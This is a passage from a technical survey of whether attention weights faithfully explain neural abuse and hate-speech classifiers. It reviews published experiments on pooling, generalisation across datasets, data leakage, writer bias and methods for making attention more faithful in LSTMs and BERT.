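Jacovi and Goldberg explain why researchers keep concluding that explanation methods are not faithful. An explanation is simpler than the model it describes, so it leaves something out, and for some inputs the omission will matter. Anyone who looks for a counterexample will eventually find one, and researchers have found them for gradients and other methods as well as for attention. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore call for a measure of how faithful a method is, which would show whether it is faithful enough for a particular use. They did not supply one, and two years later Bibal and colleagues still considered how to evaluate faithfulness an open question.

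How well attention weights explain a model's decisions can vary with the type of input. *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?* (2026) tested one attention mechanism for detecting fake speech on two kinds of attack. On replayed recordings, attention correlated at 0.62 with the measured contribution to the decision. On synthetic speech, the correlation was −0.28, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and one group of acoustic features consistently attracted attention even though removing it reduced errors. The attention maps were numerically stable in both cases, so looking at them would not have revealed the difference.

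How well attention weights explain an abuse classifier's predictions could likewise vary between comments with explicit slurs, comments with implicit abuse and harmless comments. A single figure for all three would hide this variation, so a moderation team would need to measure each kind separately before deciding where to show highlights.

### Where the two sides agree

Jain and Wallace later worked with Wiegreffe and Pinter on *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020). The four agree that it is misleading to explain a prediction with a heat map of attention over the original words when the encoder has mixed information between them. They instead extract a short passage and train a separate classifier that receives only that passage. Attention weights can be used to choose the passage and don't have to be faithful, because the second classifier cannot use words outside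 it.

Both sides also accept that recurrent networks can make nearly the same predictions with very different attention weights, at least on some datasets. Wiegreffe and Pinter write that this should concern anyone who expects attention to give the one true explanation of a decision.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about the word "explanation". Some researchers use it for any plausible account of a decision, even one that may not describe how the decision was made, like the reasons people give for their own past actions. In that sense, a second account does not refute the first, and explanations should be tested by asking people about them, which Jain and Wallace did not do. Jain and Wallace wanted to know which words were responsible for the output, and Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that the existence of very different weights is a relevant objection for that purpose. The two sides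 could therefore agree on every experimental result and still disagree about whether attention is explanation. According to Bibal and colleagues, Liu and colleagues think the debate came too early, before anyone had a good definition of an explanation or a good way to evaluate one.

Experiments can measure how far a network's attention weights can change before its predictions get worse. The result differed between film reviews and diabetes records, and neither Wiegreffe and Pinter nor Vashishth and colleagues measured it on abusive comments.

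## Whether attention improves accuracy and generalisation on abusive text

*Cyberbullying Governance on Social Media* (2026), a review of detection methods, says that deep networks with attention go beyond keyword matching and can recognise implicit bullying. Testing whether attention helps requires comparing two networks that differ only in how they combine their hidden states. In such a comparison on the Greek and Wikipedia comments, attention gained about one point at best over using the last hidden state. Most other comparisons change something else along with the attention layer.

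### Attention against maximum pooling

Baruah, Barbhuiya and Dey (2019), in *ABARUAH at SemEval-2019 Task 5*, compared maximum pooling with attention pooling in a BiLSTM, keeping every other setting the same. They took part in HatEval, a competition on detecting hate speech against women and immigrants in tweets. They trained both versions on 9,000 English tweets and tested them on 1,000 development tweets, of which 427 were hateful. They then repeated the experiment after stemming, which cuts words down to a common stem, and after removing very common words such as "the". The last column of the table gives weighted F1.

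| Text | Pooling | Correct labels | Hateful tweets found, of 427 | Harmless tweets flagged, of 573 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Maximum | 748 | 311 | 136 | 0.748 |
| Full | Attention | 737 | 299 | 135 | 0.737 |
| Stemmed | Maximum | 674 | 329 | 228 | 0.675 |
| Stemmed | Attention | 698 | 222 | 97 | 0.689 |

On the full text, the model classified 11 fewer tweets correctly with attention than without it. That gap of 1.1 points is smaller than the standard error for an accuracy of 74.8 per cent on 1,000 tweets, which is √(0.748 × 0.252 / 1000), or about 1.4 points.

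Since both networks labelled the same tweets, a paired test would be more sensitive. It uses only the d tweets that one network got right and the other got wrong. Under chance alone, the difference between the networks has a standard error of about √d tweets, so a gap of 11 is significant at the 5 per cent level only if d is below about 32. Baruah and colleagues do not report d, but two networks that each mislabel a quarter of the tweets probably differ on more than 32.

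On the stemmed text, the attention network got 24 more tweets right than the one with maximum pooling, and here the published counts are enough to show that the gap isn't significant. Attention labelled 131 more harmless tweets correctly and 107 fewer hateful ones, so the networks must have differed on at least 238 tweets. The standard error of the gap is therefore at least 15 tweets, which makes the gap less than 1.6 standard errors. The networks differed mainly in how many tweets they flagged, 319 with attention and 557 with maximum pooling, and a different threshold might have had much the same effect. If both labels count equally, as in macro F1, attention's advantage shrinks from 1.4 points to 0.3.

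Logistic regression on short character sequences, a much simpler method, scored 0.744 on the stemmed text and beat both networks. The choice of preprocessing also mattered more than the choice of pooling.

### Attention against the last hidden state

The gain is larger in *HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020), which presents about 20,000 posts from Twitter and the social network Gab, labelled hateful, offensive or normal. Adding attention to a bidirectional recurrent network raised macro F1 from 0.575 to 0.614 and AUC from 0.767 to 0.795. Accuracy rose from 59.5 to 62.1 per cent, which is about 50 more correct labels on a test set of roughly 1,900 posts.

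But the network without attention classified each text from its last hidden state, so any pooling over all the hidden states might have produced some of this gain. The networks also differed in size, because tuning selected 128 units for the one without attention and 64 for the one with it. Mathew and colleagues also trained a network that combined convolutional and recurrent layers and used maximum pooling instead of attention. It scored 0.606, close to the attention network's score, though its design differed in other ways too.

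BERT scored 0.674 on the same data, so replacing the encoder improved the score more than adding attention to the recurrent encoder did. Changing where BERT's attention goes seems to have little effect on accuracy. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025) trained one of BERT's attention heads to match words that people had highlighted. Macro F1 averaged 0.682 over five runs, which differs from the earlier BERT result by less than the standard deviation between runs (0.010).

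### Finding the target of the abuse

Attention might be more useful for targeted abuse, where the classifier has to connect an insult with the person or group it is aimed at. OffensEval, the 2019 competition on OLID, is the best place to check this, especially level B (targeted or untargeted) and level C (individual, group or other).

Both test sets were small and unbalanced. Level B had 213 targeted tweets and 27 untargeted ones, and level C had 100 tweets about individuals, 78 about groups and 35 about other targets. The level B training data were similarly unbalanced, with 3,876 targeted and 524 untargeted tweets. Around 75 teams entered level B and 66 entered level C.

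Mut Altin, Bravo and Saggion (2019) describe one of the attention systems in *LaSTUS/TALN at SemEval-2019 Task 6*, and Zhang, Xu and Zhao (2019) describe another in *CN-HIT-MI.T at SemEval-2019 Task 6*. For comparison, the table includes two BiLSTMs with no reported attention layer. One is the organisers' baseline, and the other is from *Bidirectional Recurrent Models for Offensive Tweet Classification* by Cambray Roma and Podsadowski (2019). The table gives macro F1 on the test sets, with competition ranks in brackets.

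| System | Level B | Level C |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written keyword rules | 0.755 (1st) | – |
| Team that won level A with BERT | 0.716 (4th) | 0.56–0.57 (18th) |
| BERT, winner of level C | – | 0.660 (1st) |
| BiLSTM with attention, Mut Altin and colleagues | 0.662 (21st) | 0.569 (16th) |
| Two-layer BiLSTM with attention, Zhang and colleagues | 0.638 (30th) | 0.549 (22nd) |
| BiLSTM, Zampieri and colleagues | 0.660 | 0.470 |
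| BiLSTM, Cambray Roma and Podsadowski | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Always the commonest label | 0.470 | 0.213 |

At level B, the systems with attention did no better than the plain BiLSTMs, and the keyword rules beat all of them by at least nine points. The rules were not good at telling offensive tweets from harmless ones, where the same team came 76th.

Small differences at level B also mean very little. Mut Altin and colleagues' system labelled 205 of the 240 tweets correctly, and Zhang and colleagues' system labelled 202. That difference of three tweets accounts for 2.4 points of macro F1 and nine places in the ranking, because half of the score depends on the 27 untargeted tweets. Mut Altin and colleagues also submitted three versions of the same attention network, which differed only in training procedure and number of units. Their level B scores ranged from 0.615 to 0.662, a wider gap than that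 between any two BiLSTMs in the table.

At level C, the two attention systems scored 3 to 10 points higher than the plain BiLSTMs. This is the most encouraging result for attention in the competition, but the systems also differed in other ways. Mut Altin and colleagues used word vectors trained on 20 million tweets and kept hashtags and emojis. Cambray Roma and Podsadowski deleted hashtags and user mentions, either of which can help show whom a tweet is about, and trained on only 80 per cent of the data. All the recurrent systems scored well below the winning BERT system. The "other" targets were especially hard. Mut Altin and colleagues' system recognised 11 of the 35, and Zhang and colleagues' system recognised 8.

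Of these teams, only Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of attention separately. In five-fold cross-validation on the training tweets, adding attention to a one-layer BiLSTM raised macro F1 from 0.610 to 0.632 at level B and from 0.527 to 0.544 at level C. The gain was smaller at level A, which covers only whether a tweet is offensive, from 0.749 to 0.757. This pattern fits the idea that attention helps more when the label depends on the target.

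The evidence is thin, however. Zhang and colleagues do not say how their plain network combined its hidden states, and they do not report the spread between runs. Other small changes had effects of a similar size. Adding a second recurrent layer while keeping the attention lowered the level C score to 0.513, below that of the plain network. The score rose to 0.549 when they passed the outputs of both layers to the attention layer. Cleaning up the tweets before training raised F1 by 3.1 points, more than attention did at any level.

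Even a high score at level C would not show that a network had found the words that identify the target. The label is only "individual", "group" or "other", so a network could get many tweets right by learning that plural nouns such as "liberals" usually mean a group.

### How much performance falls on other datasets

A classifier that does well on held-out tweets from its own dataset may still do badly on other datasets. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (Yin and Zubiaga, 2021) reviewed studies that trained a classifier on one dataset and tested it on another. BERT's macro F1 fell by 2 to 30 points. Macro F1 fell by more than 30 points between Twitter datasets for a recurrent network and for a network combining convolutional and recurrent layers.

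BERT uses attention throughout, but it is also trained on a huge amount of ordinary text before it is trained to classify abuse. These comparisons do not separate the two advantages, so BERT's smaller losses do not show that attention improves generalisation.

The choice of datasets seems to matter at least as much as the network. One study in the review used FastText, a simple classifier that averages word vectors. It scored above 70 when trained on any one of three datasets and tested on the other two, but around 60 or less when the training or test data came from outside that group. A classifier without attention can therefore transfer fairly well between similar datasets. BERT classifiers trained on OLID and on another Twitter collection also did well on each other's data. The researchers attributed this to the similar search terms used to collect the two datasets.

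Chakrabarty and colleagues trained their best attention network on their racism and sexism tweets together with their hate speech tweets, counted all three kinds of abuse as harassment, and tested it on the harassment dataset. Its weighted F1 was 64.50, compared with 72.75 when it was trained on the harassment data itself. The lower score is only 1.5 points above the 63.0 that a program would get by always answering "not harassment". They did not train a version without attention, so attention may have reduced or increased the drop, but it did not prevent it.

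There is a simple reason why attention might fail to transfer. The learned query v is fixed after training, and it gives high scores to whatever helped to separate the labels in the training data. The same words may be much less useful on another platform. Agrawal and Awekar (2018), in *Deep Learning for Detecting Cyberbullying Across Multiple Social Media Platforms*, counted swear words in three datasets:

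| Dataset | Abusive posts that contain swearing | Posts with swearing that are abusive |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia discussions | 69% | 49% |
| Twitter, racism and sexism | 18% | 42% |
| Formspring, a question-and-answer site popular with teenagers | 59% | 22% |

A network trained on Wikipedia would probably learn to give swear words a lot of weight. That would not help it detect the 82 per cent of abusive Twitter posts that contain no swearing, and it could cause many false alarms on Formspring, where most posts with swearing are not bullying. Attention does not obviously solve this problem, which also affects plain pooling because the rest of the network learns from the same training data.

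These cross-dataset results date from 2018 to 2021 and are a poor guide to how well current large language models generalise. The pooling question also differs for these models. A model that answers a prompt with a label has no separate pooling layer to replace, although researchers can add a classification layer to its hidden states.

A classifier may get a low F1 on new data because its threshold no longer suits the data, as with Perspective on ToxiGen, even if it can still recognise the abuse. Most of the cross-dataset studies report F1 at a single threshold, so their results don't show whether a low score comes from the threshold or from a failure to recognise the abuse.

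### A claim of transfer across platforms

Agrawal and Awekar made the most ambitious claim about generalisation. They trained four kinds of network, including a BiLSTM with attention, on posts from Formspring, Twitter and Wikipedia, and concluded that what a network learns on one dataset can transfer to others. They reported F1 scores of about 0.9 on each dataset, while the older classifiers they tried scored at most 0.49 on Formspring, 0.77 on Twitter and 0.73 on Wikipedia.

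Attention contributed little to those scores. Adding it to the BiLSTM raised F1 from 0.86 to 0.91 on Formspring and from 0.85 to 0.87 on Wikipedia. On Twitter, F1 stayed at 0.93 for racism and fell from 0.92 to 0.90 for sexism. Agrawal and Awekar describe the differences between the convolutional network and the two BiLSTMs as not significant.

Arango, Pérez and Poblete found in *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think* (2019) that the scores were also too high. Abusive posts are rare in all three datasets, so Agrawal and Awekar had copied them to triple their number and balance the labels. Arango and colleagues inspected the code and found that it made the copies before splitting the data into training and test sets, so many test posts had an exact copy in the training set.

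Agrawal and Awekar used five-fold cross-validation, which tests on one fifth of the data at a time. If the three copies of a post are assigned to the five parts at random, the chance that both other copies land in the same part as a given test copy is 1/25. The other 96 per cent of abusive test posts have at least one copy in the training data, so a network can label them correctly by memorising those copies. For the attention network on Formspring, F1 on bullying posts was 0.47 without the extra copies and 0.91 with them.

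Arango and colleagues reran the experiment on the Twitter data and copied posts only within the training set. Macro F1 fell from 94.5 to 79.6. They then trained the network on the whole Twitter dataset and tested it on the HatEval tweets, where it scored 47.2 and found only 13 per cent of the hateful tweets. They used the BiLSTM without attention because the original study had reported similar results for all its networks. These figures are not direct evidence about the version with attention.

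Agrawal and Awekar used the attention version in their transfer experiments. When they applied a trained network to a new platform without further training, precision was relatively high but recall was very low, which they attributed to differences in the kind of bullying. Arango and colleagues report an F1 below 10 per cent when the network was trained on Twitter and tested on the other two platforms.

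Dadvar and Eckert (2018), in *Cyberbullying Detection in Social Networks Using Deep Learning Based Models*, reproduced the study and added about 54,000 posts from YouTube. According to Arango and colleagues, transfer from Twitter to YouTube reached an F1 of 15 per cent. Dadvar and Eckert found that the deep networks did better than older methods on the YouTube data, so the architectures could learn from YouTube posts even though what they had learned on Twitter helped little.

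### Recognising writers instead of abuse

The Twitter dataset had another flaw that affects much of the research on attention. Arango and colleagues found that one person had written 44 per cent of the sexist tweets and another had written 96 per cent of the racist ones. A program that only recognised these two people, and labelled all of the first person's tweets sexist and all of the second's racist, would reach an F1 of 87 per cent.

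When Arango and colleagues made sure no writer appeared in both the training and test data, the BiLSTM's macro F1 fell to 34.9, and it found only 3.5 per cent of the hateful tweets. It had apparently learned much more about how a few people write than about hate speech in general.

Chakrabarty and colleagues used the same racism and sexism dataset when they found contextual attention's five-point gain on racist tweets. In one of their pairs of similar test and training tweets, both claim in nearly the same words that Muslims "exterminated" another religious group. Since one person wrote almost all of the racist tweets, that person probably wrote both. Contextual attention may therefore have become better at detecting one writer's favourite phrases, which would help on this test set but hardly at all on other text.

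Arango and colleagues tried to repair the dataset by keeping at most 250 tweets per writer for each label and adding hateful tweets from another collection. Although the new training set had about half as many tweets, the BiLSTM's macro F1 on HatEval rose from 47.2 to 54.1, and its F1 on hateful tweets rose from 21.6 to 62.3.

The improvement on hateful tweets overstates the overall gain, because the network now also flagged about two thirds of the harmless tweets. Even so, changing the training data while keeping the same network design raised macro F1 by 7 points. Baruah and colleagues also used HatEval data, and in their comparison, replacing maximum pooling with attention changed F1 by little more than a point in either direction.

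Even tweets from the same competition can differ enough to lower a classifier's score. Baruah and colleagues entered their network with maximum pooling in HatEval, where its macro F1 was 0.51 on the test tweets, compared with about 0.74 on the development tweets. It still placed eighth out of 71. They did not run the attention version on the test set, so their results don't show whether its score would have dropped less.

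### Spreading attention out

The usual argument for attention is that it lets a classifier focus on a few important words. In *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists*, Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022) worry instead that classifiers focus too much on single words. A hate speech classifier may learn that "women" or "Muslim" often occurs in hateful posts and then flag harmless posts that contain the word. To reduce this bias, they train BERT to spread its attention more evenly.

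In BERT, every token has its own attention weights over all the tokens in the text, and the encoder uses them to build that token's next hidden state. Attanasio and colleagues average these weights across the attention heads of a layer and apply another softmax, which gives weights a_ij for how much token i draws on token j. They then compute the entropy

H_i = −Σ_j a_ij ln a_ij.

Entropy is highest when the weights are equal and falls as they concentrate on fewer tokens. Averaging H_i over all the tokens gives one value for each layer, H^ℓ. Training minimises

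L = L_C − α Σ_ℓ H^ℓ,

where L_C is the usual penalty for wrong labels and α sets how strongly the method rewards spread-out attention. Lower entropy in any layer makes the total loss larger, whichever words are responsible. The method therefore needs no list of group names.

The extra softmax makes the differences in entropy small. With ten tokens, equal weights have an entropy of ln 10, or 2.30. A token that attends only to one other token has an entropy of 0 without the extra softmax but 2.23 with it. The penalty therefore varies within a narrow range, and α has to be large enough for such small differences to matter.

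Attanasio and colleagues tested the method on English and Italian tweets about women and on MLMA, a collection of tweets with various targets. They also used sentences made by adding the name of a group to templates such as "I hate all" and "I love all". For each group, half of these sentences are hateful, so a classifier that reacts only to the name cannot do well. The template scores below are AUC computed over sentences that mention the same group, then averaged over groups. The test scores are F1 on the hateful label.

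| Dataset | Templates, BERT | Templates, spread-out attention | Test tweets, BERT | Test tweets, spread-out attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misogyny, English | 70.97 | 80.08 | 70.21 | 70.83 |
| Misogyny, Italian | 47.30 | 48.59 | 83.56 | 84.68 |
| MLMA, English | 69.38 | 74.31 | 70.14 | 91.88 |

All six scores improved, but not all of the improvements mean much. The new classifier gained almost 22 points on the MLMA test tweets, but it may have done so by flagging nearly everything. Because 88 per cent of that dataset is hateful, a program that called every tweet hateful would score about 93.8. The results on the MLMA templates also suggest that the classifier flagged too much. Its F1 on hateful sentences was 67.45, close to the 66.7 that such a program would get, and its weighted F1 over both labels fell from 50.24 to 40.09. On the Italian templates, both classifiers had an AUC below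 50, so neither could separate hateful from harmless sentences.

The best evidence for the method comes from the English misogyny data, where AUC on the templates rose by 9 points and F1 on ordinary test tweets did not get worse. The new classifier also stopped flagging a tweet in which a woman described herself as a victim of rape and abuse. But the method's bias scores had a standard deviation of 13 per cent over ten runs, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

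An older method, which makes BERT rely less on words from a list of group names, reached an AUC of 78.11 on the same templates. When Attanasio and colleagues removed "woman" and "women" from the list, the AUC was only 68.58, worse than ordinary BERT. This shows the advantage of a method that doesn't require anyone to predict which words will cause problems.

They also used entropy to find the words that ordinary BERT had learned to process with the least context. For English misogyny, these included "girls", "stupid", "shut" and "trying", as well as several obscenities. Some of these words are insults, and others probably stand out because of how the tweets were collected. A classifier that concentrates on such words can do well on test tweets from the same collection but fail on others.

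On the English and Italian test tweets, BERT did at least as well when training discouraged concentrated attention, so a transformer may not need to focus sharply on a few words to detect abuse. These results do not show that additive attention is harmful, because Attanasio and colleagues changed the weights that BERT uses to mix information between tokens. A pooling layer could still give a high weight to one hidden state that reflects a wide context. However, the method also spreads out the attention weights of the opening marker, whose hidden state BERT classifies, and in the last layer those weights work much like pooling weights.

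HateXplain, however, provides some evidence that attention helps. Mathew and colleagues used AUC to measure how well their networks ranked harmless posts that mention a group below abusive posts that do not. Adding attention to the recurrent network raised this AUC from 0.604 to 0.662, so it seems to have reduced false alarms about group names. As before, the two networks also differed in size and in what they pooled, and nobody has yet repeated the comparison with attention as the only difference.

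## What an attention weight refers to after words have been mixed

An attention weight applies to a hidden state, although a heat map shows it on a word. Tutek and Šnajder (2020) point out in *Staying True to Your Word* that if the encoder has mixed information between positions, the weight at "idiots" refers to "idiots" in its context rather than to the word alone. In recurrent networks, researchers have tried to tie the weights more closely to individual words by changing what the hidden states contain. For transformers, they have mostly looked for better ways to trace the weights back to words.

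### When hidden states are nearly alike

In this example, a comment has three tokens, and each token's hidden state has two coordinates. The output layer adds the coordinates of the pooled vector and uses the function σ from earlier to turn the sum into a probability.

| Hidden states | Attention weights | Pooled vector | Probability of "abusive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly alike: (1.0, 1.1), (1.1, 1.0), (1.1, 1.2) | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | (1.09, 1.17) | 0.91 |
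| The same | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | (1.02, 1.10) | 0.89 |
| Different: (−1, 0), (0, 1), (2, 1) | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | (1.5, 0.9) | 0.92 |
| The same | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | (−0.6, 0.2) | 0.40 |

A weighted sum lies among the vectors that go into it. If those vectors are close together, every set of weights gives nearly the same sum, so a heat map of the weights is almost no help in explaining the decision. Shifting weight from one vector to another can reverse the label when the vectors are far apart.

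Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, measured how alike the hidden states of real networks are. Their measure, conicity, is the average cosine between each hidden state and the mean of all of them:

conicity(H) = (1/n) Σ_j cos(h_j, h̄).

Conicity is 1 when all the hidden states point the same way. In the example, it is above 0.99 for the first set and 0.42 for the second. In an LSTM, the usual kind of recurrent encoder, conicity ranged from 0.43 to 0.77 across the datasets tested, compared with 0.02 to 0.30 for vectors pointing in random directions.

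So the hidden states are much more alike than chance would predict, though a cosine of 0.43 still means an angle of about 65 degrees. Conicity was highest, at 0.77, on the baseball and hockey posts and on the tweets about drug side effects. Jain and Wallace found the weakest agreement between attention and gradients on the sports posts, which is consistent with similar hidden states weakening that agreement. But agreement on the tweets was among the strongest they found, so similar hidden states can't be the whole reason for weak agreement.

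### Making the hidden states more diverse

Mohankumar and colleagues tried two ways to make the hidden states less similar. The first changes the LSTM so that, at each step, it subtracts from the new hidden state the component along the mean of the earlier ones. The second keeps the standard LSTM but adds λ · conicity(H) to the training loss, which penalises similar hidden states. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

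| Dataset | Conicity, ordinary LSTM | Conicity, with penalty | Accuracy, ordinary LSTM | Accuracy, with penalty | Accuracy, with subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film review sentences (SST) | 0.68 | 0.20 | 81.79 | 79.95 | 80.05 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.69 | 0.08 | 89.49 | 88.54 | 88.71 |
| Yelp reviews | 0.53 | 0.06 | 95.60 | 95.40 | 96.00 |
| Amazon reviews | 0.50 | 0.05 | 93.73 | 92.90 | 93.04 |
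| Hospital records, diabetes | 0.61 | 0.08 | 92.31 | 91.99 | 87.05 |
| Tweets on drug side effects | 0.77 | 0.24 | 87.02 | 87.04 | 83.20 |

The penalty lowered scores by less than two points on all six datasets and not at all on the tweets, which are the closest to abusive comments in length. The subtraction caused larger drops on some datasets, about four points on the tweets and five on the diabetes records. Both methods lowered scores more on questions about CNN articles, where accuracy fell from 63.07 to 58.19 with the penalty and to 54.30 with the subtraction.

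After either change, shuffling the weights altered the output much more, and removing hidden states in order of weight changed the label sooner. Once the hidden states differ, shuffling the weights almost automatically changes the output, as the small example shows. In a better test, Mohankumar and colleagues trained a second program for each network to pick out a short set of input words from which the network could still predict the label. On the tweets, those words received 28 per cent of the attention in the ordinary LSTM and 76 per cent in the LSTM with the penalty. The sets were somewhat longer with the penalty (31 per cent of the words against 23), but not nearly enough to account for the difference in attention.

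The penalty also made the weights more plausible. On Yelp reviews, the ordinary LSTM gave 28.6 per cent of its attention to punctuation, which makes up 11 per cent of the tokens. The penalty cut that share to 3.1 per cent. When annotators compared heat maps from the two networks on 200 Yelp reviews, they preferred the one from the network with the penalty 72 per cent of the time.

Hidden states can differ from one another without each mainly carrying information about its own word. A network could avoid the penalty even if its hidden state at "this" mostly carried information about "idiots", as long as the other hidden states pointed in different directions.

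### Tying each hidden state to its word

Tutek and Šnajder worked on that problem directly. They suspected that an LSTM trained only to predict a label has no reason to remember which word it read at each position. They therefore penalised the distance between each hidden state h_t and the vector e_t of the word at the same position:

L_tying = (δ/T) Σ_t ‖h_t − e_t‖²,

where T is the number of words and δ sets the strength of the penalty.

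They calculated the probability the ordinary network would output if a single hidden state had all the attention weight, to see what its hidden states contained. On AG News, the average was 0.887. Nearly every position, including those of neutral words, was enough to produce a confident prediction. In an abuse classifier, the hidden state at "the" could similarly be enough to flag a comment. With the penalty, the average fell to 0.615 as the probabilities for neutral words moved closer to 0.5.

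The next table shows F1 in per cent and the points lost when Tutek and Šnajder shuffled the weights of the trained network.

| Dataset | F1, ordinary | F1, tied | Lost by shuffling, ordinary | Lost by shuffling, tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 84.2 | 83.5 | 5.0 | 18.0 |
| AG News | 95.9 | 95.0 | 3.9 | 14.6 |
| Baseball or hockey posts | 90.9 | 91.4 | 14.1 | 43.2 |
| IMDB | 88.3 | 87.1 | 13.4 | 43.3 |
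| Hospital records, type of anaemia | 92.4 | 91.3 | 22.4 | 27.6 |

Tying lowered F1 by about a point on four datasets and raised it by half a point on the fifth. Attaching the word's vector to the hidden state is a simpler repair that hardly reduced F1, but it often changed little. On SST the network lost 4.7 points under shuffling instead of 5.0, presumably because it could classify without using the attached vector. On the same dataset, training the network to predict masked words as well as the label was nearly as effective as tying, but this training lowered F1 by 2.7 points on the anaemia records.

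The repairs may work best in shallow networks. In a preliminary test on IMDB, the tied network with three LSTM layers lost 21.3 points under shuffling, half as much as with one layer. Chakrabarty and colleagues' best abuse classifier had two recurrent layers.

Tutek and Šnajder call weights faithful if they fall on words that a human reader would judge relevant to the decision, which is closer to what Jacovi and Goldberg call plausibility. They also didn't test how the network responds when words are deleted from the text. They recommend tying or masked-word training to anyone who wants to read attention weights, but warn that neither is foolproof.

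### A separate score for the word itself

Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, did delete words. They also left the encoder as it was and changed the weighted sum to

c = Σ_j α_j s(x_j) h_j.

The extra factor s(x_j) depends only on which word is at position j, so "idiot" has the same s in every comment. In the simplest version, the network learns one number per vocabulary word, multiplies the word's vector by it and adds up the coordinates to get s. Chrysostomou and Aletras hoped that a factor that doesn't depend on context would offset some of the mixing.

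They tested five encoders, including BERT, on five datasets. With additive attention, deleting the word with the largest weight changed the label in 8.4 per cent of texts without the factor and 7.3 per cent with it, so the weights did slightly worse on this test. The factor helped when they ranked words by the product of weight and gradient, raising the share from 11.7 to 14.0 per cent. A likely reason is that each position now contributes α_j s(x_j) h_j, and the gradient includes s but the weight alone does not. Adding this factor to a classifier while still displaying the bare weights may therefore make the highlights worse.

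Chrysostomou and Aletras also deleted words in order of importance until the label changed. On the tweets about drug side effects, which average 22 words, they had to delete 88 per cent of the words without the factor and 72 per cent with it when they ranked words by attention weight. When they ranked words by weight times gradient, they had to delete 77 per cent without the factor and 34 per cent with it, or roughly 17 words and 7. The factor's effect on classification performance depended on the encoder. With additive attention and the simplest version of the factor, macro F1 on SST rose from 0.75 to 0.79 for the LSTM but fell from 0.90 to 0.88 for BERT. BERT also lost two points on the tweets.

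### One text, 144 sets of weights

The networks so far have one attention layer and so one weight per token. In a transformer, each position i produces three vectors from its hidden state: a query q_i, a key k_i and a value v_i. An attention head compares the query at one position with the keys at all positions, then adds up the values:

α_ij = exp(q_iᵀ k_j / √d) / Σ_l exp(q_iᵀ k_l / √d), o_i = Σ_j α_ij v_j,

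where d is the length of the query. The base version of BERT has 12 layers with 12 heads each. For the opening marker alone, whose final hidden state BERT classifies, that makes 144 sets of weights. A post of 30 tokens gets 4,320 weights from the marker, and a heat map has room for 30.

The rule used to reduce weights from several heads and layers to one score per word can change those scores. The highlighting tool MUTED averages the heads of the last layer, while Eilertsen and colleagues trained a single head. BERT splits some words into pieces, so the weights of those pieces also need combining. If a misspelt insult becomes four pieces with a weight of 0.05 each, adding the weights gives the word 0.20, but taking the highest gives it 0.05.

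The heads also differ in which words they link. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, found one head in which the largest weight from a verb's object went to that verb in 87 per cent of cases. In another, the largest weight from a pronoun or noun phrase went to an earlier mention of the same thing in 65 per cent of cases. A head that links mentions in this way might help a classifier connect "they" to the group under attack. But these weights are between words, so a heat map of the opening marker's weights doesn't show them.

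Heat maps usually show attention from the last layer, where a decisive word may be hard to find. In BERT before any training on a specific task, Clark and colleagues measured an entropy of 3.89 for the opening marker's weights in that layer, which is as spread out as equal weights on about 49 tokens. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (2019) reports that after training on specific tasks, the opening marker's largest weight in the last layer fell on punctuation for some tasks and, for most, on the separator, a marker that BERT places at the end of each text. This may be one reason why last-layer highlights from BERT scored so poorly against the toxic passages that Pavlopoulos and colleagues collected.

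### How much of a word is left

By the last layer, each position has taken in information from the others twelve times. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, used gradients to estimate how much each input token contributes to each hidden state. The token at the hidden state's own position supplied a median of 30.6 per cent of the total contribution after the first layer, 14.4 per cent after the sixth and 10.7 per cent after the last. In the last two layers, a token from another position contributed most to 30 per cent of the hidden states.

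Even so, a simple linear calculation on the last layer's hidden states recovered the right input token 93 per cent of the time. A vector can identify its word and still consist mostly of context. A large weight at "idiots" in the last layer is therefore attached to a hidden state that can be traced to "idiots", but the part of that state that affected the label may have come from other words. Any such words were probably nearby, because Brunner and colleagues found that a token's nearest neighbours contributed the most context in every layer they compared.

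### Whether the weights are unique in a short post

Brunner and colleagues also proved that a transformer's attention weights may not be identifiable from a head's output, because other weights would give exactly the same output.

For one position and one head, write the n attention weights as a row a. The head's output is aT, where T is a matrix with one row per token, namely the token's value vector after a final linear step. If values have d_v coordinates, the rank of T is at most the smaller of n and d_v. When n is larger than d_v, some rows of T are combinations of others, so there are changes ã to the weights for which

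ãT = 0, and therefore (a + ã)T = aT.

The new weights must still sum to 1, so the changes must sum to 0. This removes at most one dimension, leaving at least n − d_v − 1. The new weights also cannot be negative. Softmax makes every original weight greater than zero, so adding a small enough multiple of ã keeps them all nonnegative, though that multiple may have to be very small when one token has nearly all the weight.

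The earlier example with position scores of 4, 2 and 0 is the same argument in one dimension, with changes of 0.4, −0.8 and 0.4.

In BERT's base version, d_v is 768/12 = 64, so the proof guarantees alternative weights only for texts of 66 tokens or more. Most comments in the Greek and Wikipedia data are shorter than that, even allowing for words that BERT splits into pieces, so the proof doesn't cover them. Brunner and colleagues confirmed the limit by removing the part of the weights that has no effect on the output. They called the remainder effective attention. It was identical to the ordinary weights in texts of fewer than 64 tokens and diverged from them in longer texts.

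However, unique weights are not necessarily good explanations. The proof concerns the output of one head, which has many coordinates, but the label depends on a few numbers at the end of the network. Very different head outputs can lead to the same label.

Effective attention is also awkward to display, since its values can be negative and needn't sum to 1. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes an alternative that is unique and keeps the weights a probability distribution. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) objects that the proof that different weights can give the same output covers only how a head uses its weights and ignores how it computes them. Short key vectors limit which weights a head can produce, so it may be unable to produce some of those different weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter had made a similar objection to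 the use of substitute weights in recurrent networks.

### Weight that falls on markers

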